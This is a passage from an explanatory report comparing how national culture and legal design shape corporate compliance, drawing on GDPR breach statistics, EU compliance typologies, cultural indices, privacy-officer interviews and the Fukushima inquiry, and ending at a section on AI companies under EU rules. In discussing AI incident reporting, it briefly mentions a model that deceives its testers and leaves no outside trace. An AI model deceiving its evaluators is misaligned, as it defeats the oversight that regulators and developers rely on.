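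That threshold may not hold for foreign AI companies. Most businesses in the study were American companies with foreign owners, and they presumably employed many Americans, whereas an AI provider subject to EU rules may have its engineers, lawyers and managers in San Francisco or Hangzhou. DeBacker and colleagues had only 585 audits of companies incorporated outside the United States. The link with corruption looked stronger in that group, and the estimates imply that it would fade only at assets of around $1.5 billion. With so few audits, that figure is little more than a guess, but it suggests that home-country norms may still matter in larger companies when the whole company is foreign.

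A new AI regulator may also start in a weaker position than the IRS. Before October 2002, New York City could write parking tickets to diplomats but could not make them pay. The European Commission's position was closer to New York's than to the IRS's until it could fine providers of general-purpose models.

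## Statistics and surveys across countries

Most legal duties have no natural experiment like the New York parking tickets, so researchers rely on official counts and questionnaires from many countries. The official counts most relevant to an AI reporting duty are those of data breaches reported under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since May 2018, an organisation that loses control of personal data (through a hack or a misdirected email, for example) has had to tell its national data protection authority within 72 hours of finding out, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The wording is the same in every member state, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU.

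The figures below come from DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), which the law firm compiles each year from data protection authorities' numbers. The data breach reports are for the twelve months to 27 January 2026, and the fines are the total since 2018 for all violations of the GDPR.

| Country | Breach reports per 100,000 people | Total GDPR fines (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
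| Netherlands | 223.79 | 349.7 |
| Denmark | 167.12 | 0.9 |
| Finland | 132.46 | 10.6 |
| Ireland | 112.86 | 4,038.8 |
| Sweden | 82.77 | 28.3 |
| Poland | 49.27 | 22.3 |
| Germany | 40.97 | 137.4 |
| United Kingdom | 15.49 | 90.3 |
| France | 13.65 | 1,126.6 |
| Spain | 6.42 | 135.5 |
| Italy | 4.04 | 277.1 |
| Greece | 2.75 | 37.1 |
| Romania | 1.37 | 1.9 |

Relative to population, Dutch organisations reported 163 times as many breaches as Romanian ones, and 22 times as many as those in neighbouring Belgium (10.17). DLA Piper extrapolated some figures from part of the year because several authorities, including the Dutch, German and Italian ones, had not yet published full numbers for 2025.

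### From breach to report

The figures in the table depend on more than honesty, because a breach is reported only if somebody notices it, judges it serious enough and decides to send the form. Suppose two countries of equal size each have 1,000 breaches. Organisations in the first notice 80% of them, judge 75% of those reportable and report 90% of the reportable ones, which makes 540 reports. In the second, the shares are 40%, 50% and 50%, which makes 100 reports. That gap is about as wide as the real one between the Netherlands and Germany, but willingness to report accounts for a factor of only 1.8 in this example. Differences in monitoring software, staff training and lawyers' readings of the word "risk" could account for the rest. The number of breaches may also differ, since a country that keeps more of its records online has more records that can be breached.

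Some of the differences have local causes. The Netherlands had a national breach-reporting law from January 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied, so Dutch organisations already had the forms and were used to filing them. Companies that run their European business from Dublin generally report cross-border breaches to the Irish authority, wherever the affected people live. The counts also include hospitals and town councils, which have no commercial reason to avoid reporting.

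Other figures changed too quickly for culture to explain. Bulgaria's count rose from 38 to 382 in a year, and Romania's from 61 to 249. DLA Piper warns that some authorities have changed how they record reports and that it extrapolated some of the earlier figures.

Larger fines are not associated with more frequent breach reporting. Danish courts have imposed less than €1 million in GDPR fines altogether, while Italy's authority has imposed €277 million, yet Danish organisations report breaches about forty times as often as Italian ones. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because what matters to a manager is the penalty for concealing a breach, and most of the largest fines punished other offences, such as sending data abroad unlawfully.

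Either over-reporting in the north or under-reporting in the south would produce this table. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the duty to report to breaches that pose a high risk to people and extending the deadline to 96 hours. DLA Piper thinks the authorities want to reduce the large number of notifications so that they can concentrate on serious cases. If the proposal becomes law, it will provide a rough test of the over-reporting explanation. The Dutch rate should fall steeply if most Dutch reports concern trivial mistakes. If rates fall by the same proportion everywhere, over-reporting probably doesn't explain the differences between countries.

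Reports of AI incidents will be even harder to interpret. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models both require developers to report serious incidents, but so few companies are subject to them that one company's internal policy can determine a country's total. Outsiders are also less likely to notice when a company fails to report an incident. Stolen customer data often turns up for sale, which exposes a company that hid the theft, but a model that deceived its testers may leave no evidence outside the company. If a regulator receives ten reports from one developer and none from another, it can conclude that the first developer monitors its models, but it cannot tell whose models are safer.

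### Four worlds of compliance

The best-known attempt to sort countries by compliance culture concerns governments rather than companies. EU member states must write each directive into national law, a step called *transposition*, and then enforce it. *Complying with Europe* (2005), by Gerda Falkner, Oliver Treib and two colleagues, followed six labour directives, on subjects such as working time and parental leave, through the 15 states that then made up the EU. It reported that no single factor explained the 90 outcomes. The field's two favourite explanations, how badly a directive fitted existing national law and how many political actors could block it, both failed in some groups of countries.

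They therefore proposed that countries fall into groups, each with a typical way of handling EU law, and that different factors matter in each group. The table shows the version in Falkner, Hartlapp and colleagues (2007), *In Search of the Worlds of Compliance*, which added a fourth group after research in Central and Eastern Europe.

| World | What usually happens to a directive | Countries |
|---|---|---|
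| Law observance | The government transposes it on time and correctly, even against domestic interests, and the authorities enforce it | Denmark, Finland, Sweden |
| Domestic politics | The government transposes it if parties and interest groups approve; enforcement then works well | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, UK |
| Transposition neglect | Officials do nothing until the Commission intervenes, then often adopt a version that is correct only on the surface | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal |
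| Dead letters | Politics decides whether it is transposed; weak courts and inspectors then leave it without effect | Ireland, Italy, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia |

Culture is the main explanation only in the world of law observance, where breaking EU law is not socially acceptable. The typology describes how governments handle a directive, so a country in the world of domestic politics may have a good compliance record if its politicians support the directives.

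The political scientist Dimiter Toshkov, in *In search of the worlds of compliance* (2007), looked for compliance cultures directly in the European Social Survey, which asks people across Europe the same questions. General trust in other people matched the original three groups well, with the Nordic countries at the top, but respect for law did not. Respondents in Italy and Greece, both then in the world of neglect, agreed more strongly than those in any other country that laws should be obeyed all the time. Dutch and Spanish respondents were among those who agreed least.

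Toshkov then examined how the governments had behaved. In the 90 original cases, the law-observing countries met the deadline 39% of the time, the domestic-politics countries 20% and the neglecting countries 13%. With so few cases, the differences could be due to chance. He also collected the Commission's counts of overdue directives in seven policy areas from 1998 to 2005. As expected, the average per country, policy area and year was lowest in the law-observing group (6.1), higher in the domestic-politics group (7.7, counting Italy and Ireland) and highest in the neglecting group (10.1).

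The typology's more distinctive predictions failed. If politics decides each case separately, countries in the world of domestic politics should have the most erratic records. The neglecting countries' records varied more, partly because counts tend to vary more when their average is higher. But relative to the average, the law-observing countries varied most, so the prediction fails on that measure too. The ruling party's politics and the number of actors able to block a law also made no detectable difference in the countries where they should have mattered most.

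Falkner and colleagues replied that the compliance culture they described is that of the experts who put EU law into effect, and that surveys of the public may miss it. People who see rules broken every day may be especially keen to say that everyone should obey them, which would explain the Italian and Greek answers. Falkner and colleagues also doubted the Commission's counts, which rely on what governments report about themselves. Both points are fair, and the one about surveys applies to nearly every questionnaire on compliance. But they had learned about the culture by interviewing people involved with the same directives whose implementation it was supposed to explain, so their evidence for it was not independent of the outcome.

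Later work casts doubt on the typology's central claim that the same factor can work in opposite directions in different worlds. Thomson (2009) studied the timing of transposition and found that the effects ran in the same direction everywhere. Good and bad performers are also harder to tell apart when researchers look beyond the statute book to enforcement and practical application. When Falkner (2010) did so in *Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States*, she reported serious problems almost everywhere.

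### Power and administration instead of culture

Tanja Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) explain much of the same variation without culture. In *Obstinate and Inefficient*, they analysed more than 6,300 violations of EU law and found that powerful states broke it most often and small countries with efficient bureaucracies least often. Britain and Italy had similar political power in the EU, but Britain complied much better, which they attributed to its more efficient civil service.

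Börzel (2021), in *Why Noncompliance*, added a third factor, the public's readiness to object to the burdens of EU law. She counted the "reasoned opinions" sent to the 15 older member states each year from 1979 to 2012, which are formal letters in which the Commission tells a government that it is breaking EU law. A score ten points higher on her scale of bureaucratic quality was associated with about a third fewer letters. Having more votes in the Council, where governments adopt EU laws, was associated with more letters. National wealth made no clear difference once she controlled for bureaucratic quality.

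Ten more points of public opposition to the EU was associated with almost a fifth fewer letters. This fits poorly with the view that governments comply because their citizens regard the law as legitimate. Börzel argues that a government with sceptical voters can credibly refuse costly proposals in Brussels, so the laws it later has to apply suit it better.

The newer member states also pose a difficulty for cultural explanations. Many observers expected the formerly communist countries to adopt EU law on paper and ignore it, yet on average they received fewer reasoned opinions than the older members. Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016), in *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, tried to reconcile these countries' good record on transposition with case studies that found a gap between law and practice. According to Börzel, the same researchers' analysis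 of 24 directives in four policy areas suggests that this gap is no wider in the east than in the west, except in social policy, the field from which Falkner and Treib drew their "dead letters".

Börzel did not measure culture, because no data on respect for the rule of law covered her whole period. Her results therefore do not show that culture is irrelevant. She also notes that the Nordic countries combine high respect for the law with capable administrations, and that the two are hard to separate because measures of them are closely correlated.

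The GDPR reports show the same problem. Falkner and colleagues designed their worlds to describe government conduct twenty years ago, but the groups fit today's breach reports rather well. The median rates are about 132 reports per 100,000 people in the world of law observance, 17 in domestic politics, 9 in transposition neglect and 5 in dead letters. Two large exceptions are the Netherlands, which is in the domestic politics group but has the highest rate of the 31 countries surveyed, and Ireland, which is in the dead letters group but has the fifth highest. The match also supports Börzel as much as Falkner, because the Nordic countries are rich, heavily digital and well administered.

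### Chinese companies with the same certificate

A study within one country takes national culture out of the comparison. In 2006 the management researchers Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor published a study of Chinese companies certified to the quality standard ISO 9000. To get the certificate, a company must document how it controls quality and pass an audit by a private certifier. Because audits are occasional, a company can keep its manuals in order for them and run the factory differently in between.

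All the companies had the certificate, but they complied with it to different degrees. Christmann and Taylor found that companies chose their level of compliance strategically, depending on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from customers if they fell short. In the earlier cost calculation, customers as well as regulators can therefore raise *q*, the chance that somebody notices when paperwork doesn't reflect real compliance.

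The study is good evidence against treating "Chinese companies" as a single type. It does not rule out culture as a factor, because a buyer's habit of inspecting its suppliers may come from the buyer's home country. It also cannot show how Chinese companies compare with German companies that have similar customers.

A later study by Deepa Aravind and Christmann tested whether the difference matters for results, using ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management. Certified facilities as a group performed no better environmentally than uncertified ones. Only those that had implemented the standard well did better. Companies can now obtain a similar certificate for their management of AI, under ISO/IEC 42001, and counting these certificates by country would likewise combine companies that implement the standard well with those that implement it poorly.

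### How researchers score a culture

Geert Hofstede built his widely used country scores from about 116,000 questionnaires that IBM gave its employees around the world between 1967 and 1973. He first scored countries on four dimensions. *Power distance* is how far people accept unequal power, and *individualism* is how loosely they are tied to groups. *Masculinity* is how much they value competition over care, and *uncertainty avoidance* is how threatened they feel by ambiguity. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence.

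Uncertainty avoidance sounds closest to compliance, and Hofstede calculated it like this:

uncertainty avoidance = 300 − 30*R* − *S* − 40*N*

*R* is the average answer, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), to a statement that employees should not break company rules even when they think doing so would benefit the company. *S* is the percentage of employees who intend to leave within five years. *N* is the average answer, from 1 (always) to 5 (never), to a question about how often employees feel nervous or tense at work.

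Suppose a country's employees average 3 on rules and 3 on nervousness (where a lower number means more nervous), and 30% intend to leave. The score is 300 − 90 − 30 − 120 = 60. If the nervousness average falls to 2.5, the score rises to 80, even though the employees' views on rules have not changed. That 20-point rise is about the gap between Germany (65) and France (86).

The psychologist Michele Gelfand measured something closer to rule-following. She calls a culture *tight* if it has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and *loose* if its norms are weak and it tolerates deviance. In a 2011 study, she and her colleagues asked 6,823 people in 33 countries how far they agreed with six statements, including that people in their country almost always comply with social norms. Pakistan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea scored as tight, and Ukraine, Hungary, the Netherlands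 and Greece as loose.

Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance index and Gelfand's tightness index contradict each other on some of the countries that matter most. Greece has the highest uncertainty avoidance in Hofstede's data but one of the looser cultures in Gelfand's. Singapore has the lowest uncertainty avoidance and one of the tightest cultures. Both researchers may be right, because wanting rules is different from obeying them, and Hofstede thought that anxious societies can have many rules that nobody follows. But a study of compliance could reach opposite conclusions about Singapore depending on which score it used.

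In 2002 the British management scholar Brendan McSweeney criticized the basis of Hofstede's scores. Although Hofstede had 116,000 questionnaires in total, fifteen countries, including Greece, had fewer than 200 respondents, and Singapore had 58, so the scores at the two extremes of the uncertainty scale have the least support. McSweeney's more fundamental objection was to Hofstede's assumption that IBM's staff everywhere shared the same company culture and the same occupational cultures, so that any remaining difference between countries had to be national. He saw no reason to believe this, or that a nation has one culture that a few employees of an American computer company could reveal.

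Hofstede answered that a study of national differences needs samples that are similar to each other more than it needs samples that represent each nation, and that IBM's employees provided similar samples. He added that other researchers had since found related differences in other groups. This is a reasonable defence of the scores as rough descriptions, but a much weaker defence of using them to predict how one company will behave. Hofstede had also warned against applying a country's score to individuals.

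These scores can easily produce an impressive result, as the breach reports show. Among the 15 older EU members, the rank correlation between breach reports and uncertainty avoidance is about −0.84, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. Countries where people feel more threatened by ambiguity tend to report far fewer breaches. Anxious managers may dread admitting a mistake, but a positive correlation could have been explained just as easily by anxious managers reporting everything to be safe. Income, social trust and the quality of administration also tend to decline from northern to southern Europe, and any of them might explain the difference in reporting about as well. Gelfand's scores show no clear pattern, although the loose Netherlands reports the most breaches and Portugal, which is fairly tight, reports very few.

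### What employees admit about AI

The largest international survey on AI at work comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. TechInformed reported that 58% of employees said they intentionally used AI at work. Nearly half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools like ChatGPT. Yet only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

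When more people report breaking an AI policy than having one, the percentages may refer to different groups of respondents, or some people may have had a general confidentiality rule in mind. Ranking countries by the share of employees who break AI policy would also be misleading, because employees can only break a policy that exists. In a hypothetical example, 80% of employees in one country have an AI policy at work and 40% of those break it, while in a second country 20% have a policy and 70% of those break it. Rule-breakers then make up 32% of all employees in the first country and 14% in the second, so the first country looks worse even though more of its employees have a policy and a larger share of them follow it.

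People also judge themselves by local standards. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, only 30% of Australians thought that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. An Australian who distrusts AI may use it more carefully than other people, which would lower Australia's admitted misuse, or may be quicker to call an ordinary shortcut inappropriate, which would raise it. The survey cannot separate these effects. Respondents in some countries may also doubt that the survey is anonymous, and a word like "policy" may suggest a binding order in one language and advice in another.

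In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues showed how badly survey comparisons can be distorted when people in different countries interpret the same answer scale differently. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had governed for seven decades. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the influence of several invented people described in the survey. After the researchers used these ratings to adjust for differences in how respondents used the scale, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese. A survey about AI could similarly ask respondents how serious a breach it is for an employee to paste a customer list into a public chatbot, then ask what they do themselves.

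Company surveys are also difficult to interpret because the organisations that pay for them often sell something. In 2025 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, reported that 77% of the organisations they surveyed were working on AI governance. Such surveys mostly reach companies that already employ privacy or governance staff, and "working on" can mean anything from running a safety team to holding a meeting.

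Figures on readiness for the EU AI Act deserve even more suspicion. Compliance software vendors gain customers if most companies appear unprepared, while managers answering for their own companies have a reason to say they are ready. These biases distort the figures in opposite directions, by unknown amounts. Survey answers from early 2026 are also out of date, because companies that said they were ready for the high-risk rules usually meant the old August 2026 deadline.

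Many managers could not say meaningfully whether they were ready for the planned EU AI Act, because it was unclear whether their AI systems would count as high-risk. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, examined 106 AI systems used in companies and could not clearly classify 40% of them as either high-risk or not under the Act.

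## Studies inside companies

A questionnaire collects only the answers that managers choose to give. Researchers who spend two hours with the person responsible for a legal duty, and then read the company's procedures, can find out who does the work and who has the power to stop a project. These studies have small samples, usually of companies that were happy to be studied. The most thorough cross-country study of this kind covers privacy officers, the managers in charge of how a company handles personal data.

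### Privacy officers in five countries

Bamberger and Mulligan compared large companies in Germany, Spain and France with American companies they had studied earlier in *Privacy in Europe* (2013). Their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added the United Kingdom. The European countries were all applying the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive through their own national laws. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, so the results describe the earlier rules.

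Between 2008 and 2012 Bamberger and Mulligan held more than sixty interviews, most of them face to face. They asked lawyers, academics, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name the leading privacy officers, then interviewed the people named. They also spoke to regulators, and to engineers and managers who had to carry out the officers' policies. The interviews therefore describe admired companies rather than average ones. The national groups were also small, and the job titles listed for Spain, for example, add up to seven people.

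| | What the law asked | The privacy officer | Staff | Who else had a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Few general rules; a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices | Senior manager with wide discretion | In one company, 20 full-time and 300 more in business units | Campaigners, the press, other privacy officers |
| Germany | A comprehensive law that needed interpretation; an independent officer compulsory | Senior, in regular contact with the board | 4 to 17 reporting directly, and up to 300 others | Works councils |
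| Spain | Detailed rules and large fines | Usually a company lawyer | A small central group | Consumer groups and unions, through complaints |
| France | Registration of databases and detailed instructions; officer optional | Varied; often part-time | Seldom more than one or two full-time | Hardly anyone except the regulator |

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith found that the seven American companies he studied neglected privacy. Middle managers without expertise dealt with problems as they came up, and often ignored the policies that existed. By the time of the interviews, the leading American companies had privacy officers in senior management who spent about half their time with officials, campaigners and their counterparts elsewhere. The law gave these officers little guidance, so their superiors deferred to them. One officer recalled that the bosses wanted a wonderful privacy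 programme and expected the officer to tell them what that was.

German law required a privacy officer in any company where more than nine people processed personal data by computer, and barred management from punishing the officer for professional judgements. Enforcement was weak. One interviewee guessed that more than half of companies had no such officer, and thought the likely fine was too small to worry anyone. But the leading companies went well beyond the minimum. One officer got the company to change how it funded software changes so that developers received no money without privacy approval. Another described starting out alone at headquarters and writing fifteen guidelines and policies in a day, which had "absolutely no effect" because the business units had nobody to apply them.

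In Spain the officers spoke mostly of avoiding fines, and several thought full compliance impossible. One kept a dashboard that showed the company 82% compliant, and treated the other 18% as accepted risk. Another said that companies with ten million customers regarded fines as a sort of tax. One officer described plain evasion, saying that most companies did not declare transfers of data abroad because authorisation took so long. Another described a case of means–ends decoupling, in which customers worried about cloud computing were satisfied once their data was stored in a European data centre, although engineers in India, Egypt, Chile and the United States could still access it.

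French privacy officers relied on their regulator, the CNIL, to define what privacy meant. The CNIL told companies which data they could hold for which purpose, sometimes item by item, and officers visited it to discuss difficult cases. More than half of the officers spent only part of their time on privacy. One of the longer-serving officers remembered starting out "alone in the desert", in a job the rest of the company saw as a burden.

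The summary of *Privacy on the Ground* puts Germany and the United States at the strong end, France and Spain at the weak end, and the United Kingdom at neither. The 2013 article contains little about British practice. In 2007, Britain produced Europe's first handbook on privacy impact assessments. One interviewee in Spain, comparing customers in several countries, said large British companies would pay a specialist law firm to negotiate over privacy, while Spanish customers only wanted a signed promise to comply with the law.

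German officers generally said that their companies complied, while many Spanish and French officers called full compliance unattainable. An officer with experience in all four countries thought the two groups were not "speaking of the same thing". The Germans meant a well-run process by compliance, and the others meant meeting every formal requirement. A survey that asked companies whether they complied would therefore have made German companies look more compliant, whatever their actual practices.

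### Why vaguer duties went with stronger practice

Bamberger and Mulligan considered privacy practice strong when privacy had senior attention and money, people trained in it worked inside the business units, and an officer brought outside demands into decisions early. They did not measure whether customers' data was safer. A large privacy department may achieve little, and Edelman found that judges accepted such structures as proof of good conduct.

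They attribute the pattern partly to where the expertise was located. When a regulator spells out every requirement, a company needs someone to read the instructions, and a lawyer can do that from the office. When the duty is open-ended, the company has to work out what it means for each product, which takes people who understand both the products and the law. Contract negotiations differed too. German law covered data security in an appendix of about ten points, and German customers discussed security at length. Spanish law was far more detailed, and Spanish customers usually settled for a clause saying that the supplier would follow it.

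Outsiders could also argue about what an open-ended duty required. The American consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), held public workshops where campaigners and companies debated new uses of data. In Germany, works councils elected by employees had to agree to any system that monitored staff. Spanish consumer groups also had influence, but they used it to file complaints, which the officers saw as a way to extract money. French officers reported almost no outside pressure.

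Publicity put some pressure on companies. By the time of the study, 45 American states required companies to tell people when their data had leaked, and German privacy officers said that scandals and new breach rules had brought them staff and authority that the statute alone had not. Professional associations then spread privacy methods between companies. One French officer planned to introduce privacy impact assessments after hearing about them at a conference in Brussels.

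The evidence for professional networks is weaker than it looks, because Bamberger and Mulligan found their interviewees by asking well-connected people whom they admired, so the sample will be full of officers who go to conferences. Their claim about vagueness also needs qualifying. American privacy law was at least as vague in 1994, when Smith blamed its ambiguity for the neglect he found. Afterwards, the FTC began to bring cases and state laws made leaks public. The vague duty went with strong practice only once somebody was likely to notice failures, as the earlier cost calculation would predict. An AI rule that lets developers design their own safety procedures is therefore unlikely to work well without inspection or compulsory incident reports.

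### Culture or institutional design?

Much of this evidence favours the design of rules over national culture as an explanation. Germany and the United States have very different legal traditions and attitudes to privacy, yet their leading companies organised privacy work in much the same way. German companies had been subject to data protection law since 1977, but their data protection officers gained much of their influence only in the years before the interviews.

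Enforcement and company practice in France were changing during the research. From 2011 the CNIL could publicise its sanctions more widely, and its surprise inspections rose by half in 2012. In 2010 it had publicly warned Acadomia, a tutoring company, over offensive remarks about customers in its files. One officer used the case to persuade his chief executive to pay for automatic checks and for pop-up warnings beside the comment fields in the company's own software. Habits more than thirty years old seem to have begun to shift within two or three years, soon after the risk of exposure rose.

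The Spanish companies also differed from one another. Two technology companies with American connections were trying to build privacy into product development, while companies in heavily regulated industries left privacy to lawyers.

Culture may still have influenced the people who wrote the laws. Bamberger and Mulligan link the German system to a belief that companies can be trusted to supervise themselves, and concede that national traditions of self-regulation may explain part of the difference between countries. But they also draw on Bignami's *Cooperative Legalism and the Non-Americanization of European Regulatory Styles* (2011), which found that these traditions were changing and concluded that European countries were converging on a combination of tough official enforcement, public pressure on industry to regulate itself, and few lawsuits.

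One French officer, asked about reporting misconduct to the regulator, said "it's not in our culture to go denounce our company". Other French officers pointed out that their German counterparts had legal protection against dismissal and they did not. Someone without that protection has good reason to keep quiet and might well describe the reason as culture, which makes it hard to separate the effect of culture from that of legal protection.

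The GDPR could have partly tested whether the design of the law caused these differences. It requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data, to appoint an officer with protections much like those in Germany, and it ended the general duty to register databases. France and Spain thus received much of the German design. If design was the cause, their companies' practice should have moved towards Germany's, but nobody seems to have repeated the interviews to check.

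Follow-up research is partial. A later volume, *EU Personal Data Protection in Policy and Practice*, covers a different set of countries but shares Germany, France and the United Kingdom with the original study. Bamberger and Mulligan write in its foreword that its findings for those three countries confirm their own, though they are hardly neutral judges. The American law professor Ari Waldman interviewed product designers at technology companies in the United States. He reported in 2018 that privacy officers' broad talk of trust seldom reached the engineers, many of whom thought of privacy as a notice to users or a matter of encryption. His findings qualify the picture of strong practice in the United States, one of the two countries at the top in the original study.

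### One company, two legal systems

Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed different companies in each country. Robert Kagan and Lee Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* (2000) is closer to an experiment, because each of its case studies covers one multinational with similar operations in the United States and at least one other rich country.

One of the multinationals, which the researchers called PREMCO, had similar factories in the United States and Japan. American officials applied more detailed rules to its waste and punished lapses more readily, and the company's American staff put more effort into records and legal defence. Japanese officials relied more on informal advice, yet the Japanese factory's environmental performance was no worse. Across the environmental cases, the American operations generally faced more legal expense, delay and uncertainty, without a matching environmental gain.

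Outcomes did differ where the law gave workers different rights. The sociologist Laura Beth Nielsen studied how one employer dismissed staff in the United States and Canada. Canadian law entitled most dismissed workers to notice or severance pay, and they rarely sued. American workers had little general right to severance but could sue for discrimination, so the company spent more on lawyers in the United States and less on the workers it dismissed.

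These cases support Kagan's view that the legal system a company faces shapes how it complies. They are weaker evidence about managers' national habits, because a multinational's headquarters may impose one standard everywhere. A single standard would also explain why environmental results were so similar. If headquarters sets that standard to satisfy the strictest country, American lawsuits may have improved the Japanese factory too, and the comparison would then understate their effect.

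Kagan, Neil Gunningham and Dorothy Thornton later studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and found large differences between mills under the same regime. The rules in these countries had grown fairly similar by then, and managers' attitudes and pressure from neighbours explained a mill's pollution better than its jurisdiction did. Bamberger and Mulligan took their idea of a "social licence", the public tolerance that a company needs to operate, from this research.

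### How companies explain that they did not comply

Under most rules, researchers have to infer a company's reasons, but corporate governance codes require companies to state them. The codes make recommendations on matters such as how many directors should be independent, and a listed company may depart from any of them if it discloses and explains the departure. Britain developed this "comply or explain" principle in the early 1990s, and Germany adopted a code in 2002.

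David Seidl, Paul Sanderson and John Roberts read the statements of 257 listed companies in the two countries and sorted their explanations for not following recommendations. Some companies gave reasons specific to their own circumstances, such as their small size or a director who had recently left. Others objected on principle that a recommendation was ineffective or conflicted with other rules. The rest gave deficient explanations, which said the company had not followed a recommendation without giving a reason, described what it did instead, or used words that explained nothing.

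Deficient explanations are the most visible form of box-ticking, but counting them is a poor way to compare the two countries. Until 2009, German statute required companies only to declare which recommendations they had not followed. The duty to give reasons was in the code itself, which was not binding. The study's material predates the change, so a company that gave no reasons could breach the principle in the UK but satisfy the law in Germany. Even a well-argued explanation proves little about conduct, because a company with good lawyers can write a convincing defence of a weak board.

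AI rules that let developers depart from a recommended practice if they give reasons will produce the same kind of evidence. The quality of the reasons will be easy to compare across countries but may have little to do with the quality of the safety work.

### A duty that collided with local law

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies listed in the United States to let employees report doubts about the accounts confidentially and anonymously. Many multinationals opened telephone hotlines for all their staff worldwide. In May 2005 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, refused to authorise hotlines for McDonald's in France and for a French subsidiary of Exide, an American battery maker. It considered the hotlines disproportionate and feared they would become an organised system of workplace denunciation. A few weeks later a labour court in Wuppertal ruled against parts of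 the ethics code that Wal-Mart had introduced in its German shops, including the hotline, because the company had not obtained the works council's agreement.

However conscientious its managers, a company in this position could not comply with both authorities without changes. An American auditor counting hotlines would have recorded a compliance failure in France. Commentators often attributed the refusals to France's memory of the German occupation, when citizens had denounced their neighbours to the authorities. That memory may have influenced the CNIL's choice of words. The German case needs no historical explanation, because Wal-Mart had ignored a statutory right of the works council.

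The conflict over hotlines was fairly easy to resolve. In December 2005 the CNIL approved hotlines in advance as long as companies limited them mainly to accounting, auditing and bribery and protected the people accused. In 2016 France itself required larger companies to set up reporting channels. A 2019 EU directive extended a similar duty to companies with 50 or more workers, but let each country decide whether they must accept anonymous reports. In little more than a decade, a legal duty had largely replaced an objection that seemed rooted in national culture in 2005.

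### "Made in Japan"

The most famous claim that culture caused a safety failure concerns the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist, led the independent commission that Japan's parliament set up after the accident. In his preface to the English version of its report, published in July 2012, he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan". He traced its fundamental causes to Japanese habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority, and added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have produced the same result. The Japanese version of the preface did not contain this passage.

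The American political scientist Gerald Curtis, a specialist on Japan, replied in the Financial Times that blaming culture was "the ultimate cop-out". He argued that if culture explains what people did, nobody has to take responsibility for it, and that an inquiry should judge the choices people make within their culture. He also pointed out that a commission of Japanese people had just written a report attacking authority, which reflexively obedient people would be unlikely to do.

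The report's own findings give Curtis considerable support. It called the accident man-made and described collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, the plant's operator. The nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. By 2006 both the regulator and Tepco knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off its electricity, and Tepco did not act in time. Particular people, or at least particular offices, were responsible for each of these failures, and regulators in other countries have also grown too close to the industries they supervise.

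Kurokawa's claim that other Japanese people would have done the same can also be roughly checked against the Onagawa nuclear plant, which another Japanese company runs. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima and faced a tsunami of comparable height, but it shut down safely. Its builders had put it on ground nearly 14 metres above the sea, compared with about ten for the Fukushima reactors that melted down. Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati, of the University of Southern California, credited the operator's safety culture. Comparing two plants cannot rule out a national influence, since luck and geology matter too, but it shows that Japanese managers could make a different choice.

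Cultural explanations can be true despite Curtis's objection. Culture may make it hard for many managers to contradict a superior, but each of them is still responsible for staying silent. When an inquiry blames national character, it draws attention away from the individuals who deferred the sea wall and from the ministry that both promoted and regulated the industry. It also makes the remedy vague, because no law can ban groupism. Japan was able to change its regulator, and in September 2012 it moved nuclear regulation to a new, independent authority.

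A further objection applies to compliance research in particular. If a foreign regulator believes that companies from some country only tick boxes, it may accept box-ticking because it expects nothing better, or inspect them more harshly than their record deserves. Managers can also use this belief as an excuse, blaming national attitudes to paperwork for hollow risk assessments or tests they did not run.

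The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, has tried to discuss national culture without treating it as an excuse. Its country forums, which it began in Sweden in 2018 and later held in Finland and Canada, bring together staff from a country's nuclear operators and its regulator to discuss which national habits help safety and which hinder it. In Sweden, for example, participants considered how a preference for consensus makes cooperation easier but may also make people slow to voice disagreement. The forums treat such habits as a known hazard that managers have a duty to plan for, so managers who have taken part cannot claim to be unaware of them. It is hard to establish whether plants become safer as a result, because serious accidents are rare and the participants largely assess themselves.

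## How AI companies from different countries responded to the EU's rules

The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models make it easier to separate a company's habits from its regulator's, because one office supervises developers from every country. The Fukushima inquiry had no easy way to do this, because Japanese nuclear operators answered to a Japanese regulator. The EU record also covers both the first year, when the office could not fine anyone, and the months since August 2026, when it could.

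### What providers owe, and what signing changes

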